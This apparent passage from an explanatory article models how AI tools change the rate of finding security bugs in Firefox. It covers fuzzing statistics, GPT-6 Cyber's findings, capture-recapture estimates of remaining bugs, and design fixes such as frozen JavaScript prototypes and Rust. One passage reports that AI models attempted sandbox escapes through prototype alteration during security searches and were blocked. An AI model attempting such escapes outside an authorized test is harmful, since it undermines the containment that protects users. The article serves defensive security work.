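The k/t rule predicts this pattern. If a fuzzer finds new faults at a rate of k/t, the total found grows as k ln t, so each doubling of the number of tests adds the same number of faults, k ln 2. In the example program with 600 faults, running 32 machines instead of one for 1,000 hours would reveal about 150 more faults, and finding another 150 would require more than 1,000 machines.

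This result applies when more machines run the same fuzzer. Mozilla also changed its search method, so the 271 bugs it found don't contradict Böhme and Falk. To repeat their experiment with AI, researchers would have to run one model on the same code with increasing amounts of compute and count the new bugs.

### A stronger tool or a different one

The size of a fault, meaning the chance that a test triggers it, depends on the search method. A bug that needs several unusual events in the right order might appear once in a trillion of a fuzzer's random inputs, but a model can analyze the code and write a test with exactly those events, which makes the fault much larger for the model.

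If a new tool makes all the remaining faults larger, it works like a large increase in testing, producing a burst of discoveries before the old slowdown resumes. Suppose fuzzers have run for 100,000 hours on the program with 600 faults, leaving about 176, and an hour of searching with a new model is worth 1,000 hours of fuzzing. At first the model finds a fault every 2.3 hours. After 900 hours it has found nearly 100, but the next one takes about 26 hours to find. Another tenfold drop in the rate of discovery would take ten times as long.

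But a model may find only the kinds of fault it can detect well. Suppose it can find half of the 176 faults, each after an average of 100 hours, and can't find the other half at all. It finds about 56 in the first 100 hours, and after 500 hours it has almost certainly found at least 85 of the 88 it can find. Its rate of discovery falls exponentially, so the developers might think the program is nearly free of bugs when the other 88 faults remain.

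In both cases, many bugs may remain after a model stops finding new ones. If the new model is simply stronger, developers who go back to an older tool should find very little that the model missed, but if the two tools detect different bugs, the older one should still find some.

Firefox's record shows some signs of this second pattern. Fuzzing and other older methods still found about 37 of the bugs fixed in April, more than Mozilla fixed by all methods in a typical month of 2025. Firefox 159 fixed 13 flaws that could let an attacker escape from the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website. Mozilla's staff found 12 of these and an independent researcher found the other. None of the 41 flaws OpenAI found was a sandbox escape. But OpenAI may have been looking elsewhere, and many of the flaws Burnett found in Firefox 158 were in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

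Overlap between searches could help estimate how many bugs are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one search of a program finds 200 bugs and a second, independent search finds 100, of which 40 were also in the first set. This suggests that the first search found about 40% of all the bugs, so the estimated total is 500. The two searches together found 260, so about 240 would remain.

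This estimate is too low if both searches find the same easy bugs, and too high if they cover different parts of the program. The published Firefox figures don't show how many bugs both searches found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws*, GPT-6 Cyber also identified 30 known issues that were more serious than people had thought. But to estimate how many bugs are still unknown, OpenAI would have to count every known bug the model found, whatever its severity.

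New models can also make old bugs easier for attackers to find. If Mozilla searches Firefox with a new model and fixes what it finds before attackers have a model as good, attackers will find fewer bugs. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, which gave defenders a head start. That head start helps only if defenders fix the bugs and users install the updates in time.

### Preventing faults instead of finding them

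Finding every bug in today's code would not prevent new ones, because programmers keep adding code and some fixes introduce new bugs. HeadTopics mentions a problem that appeared in Firefox 158 and reduced the quality of some video calls until Firefox 161 fixed it. In May, Mozilla planned to have AI check each change as programmers add it, in addition to searching the existing code.

With such checks, fewer new faults enter the program. In the earlier example, where features add ten faults a month and one repair in five is bad, the number of faults settles at 250. If automatic checks caught nine in ten of the new faults from features, it would settle at 25. The checks might also catch some bad repairs, which would lower the number slightly further.

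Developers can also change a program's design so that a whole class of faults can't occur or can't do harm. Mozilla did this after outside researchers reported several ways to escape from Firefox's sandbox. All of them involved altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take some of their behaviour. Mozilla froze prototypes by default in the most privileged part of the browser instead of repairing each flaw separately.

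Mozilla's engineers later read the records of their AI searches and saw that models had often tried to escape in this way, but the frozen templates had stopped them. This is better evidence than a search that reports no bugs, because the records show that the models looked for this kind of flaw and could not exploit it.

A design change like this works on faults of every size, including those so small that testing would take centuries to reveal them, and nobody has to find the individual faults first. But the gain can't exceed the share of remaining failures that comes from that class of faults. To gain a full nine of reliability from a single change, developers would have to eliminate a class that causes 90% of the remaining failures.

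Memory errors are a larger class. In a use-after-free fault, a program keeps using memory after releasing it for other purposes. By Tamindir's count, these faults made up 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, and 77 of the 108 that Mozilla rated high. If Mozilla had eliminated them all beforehand, that release would have had 70 flaws to fix, 31 of them high-severity. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.4 overall and 3.5 for the high-severity flaws, or roughly half a nine at best.

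The programming language Rust prevents most such errors by checking how a program uses memory before the program runs. Mozilla was one of the first companies to use Rust, but Holley wrote that the company can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. Rust also prevents only some classes of vulnerability, and a rewrite would introduce new bugs.
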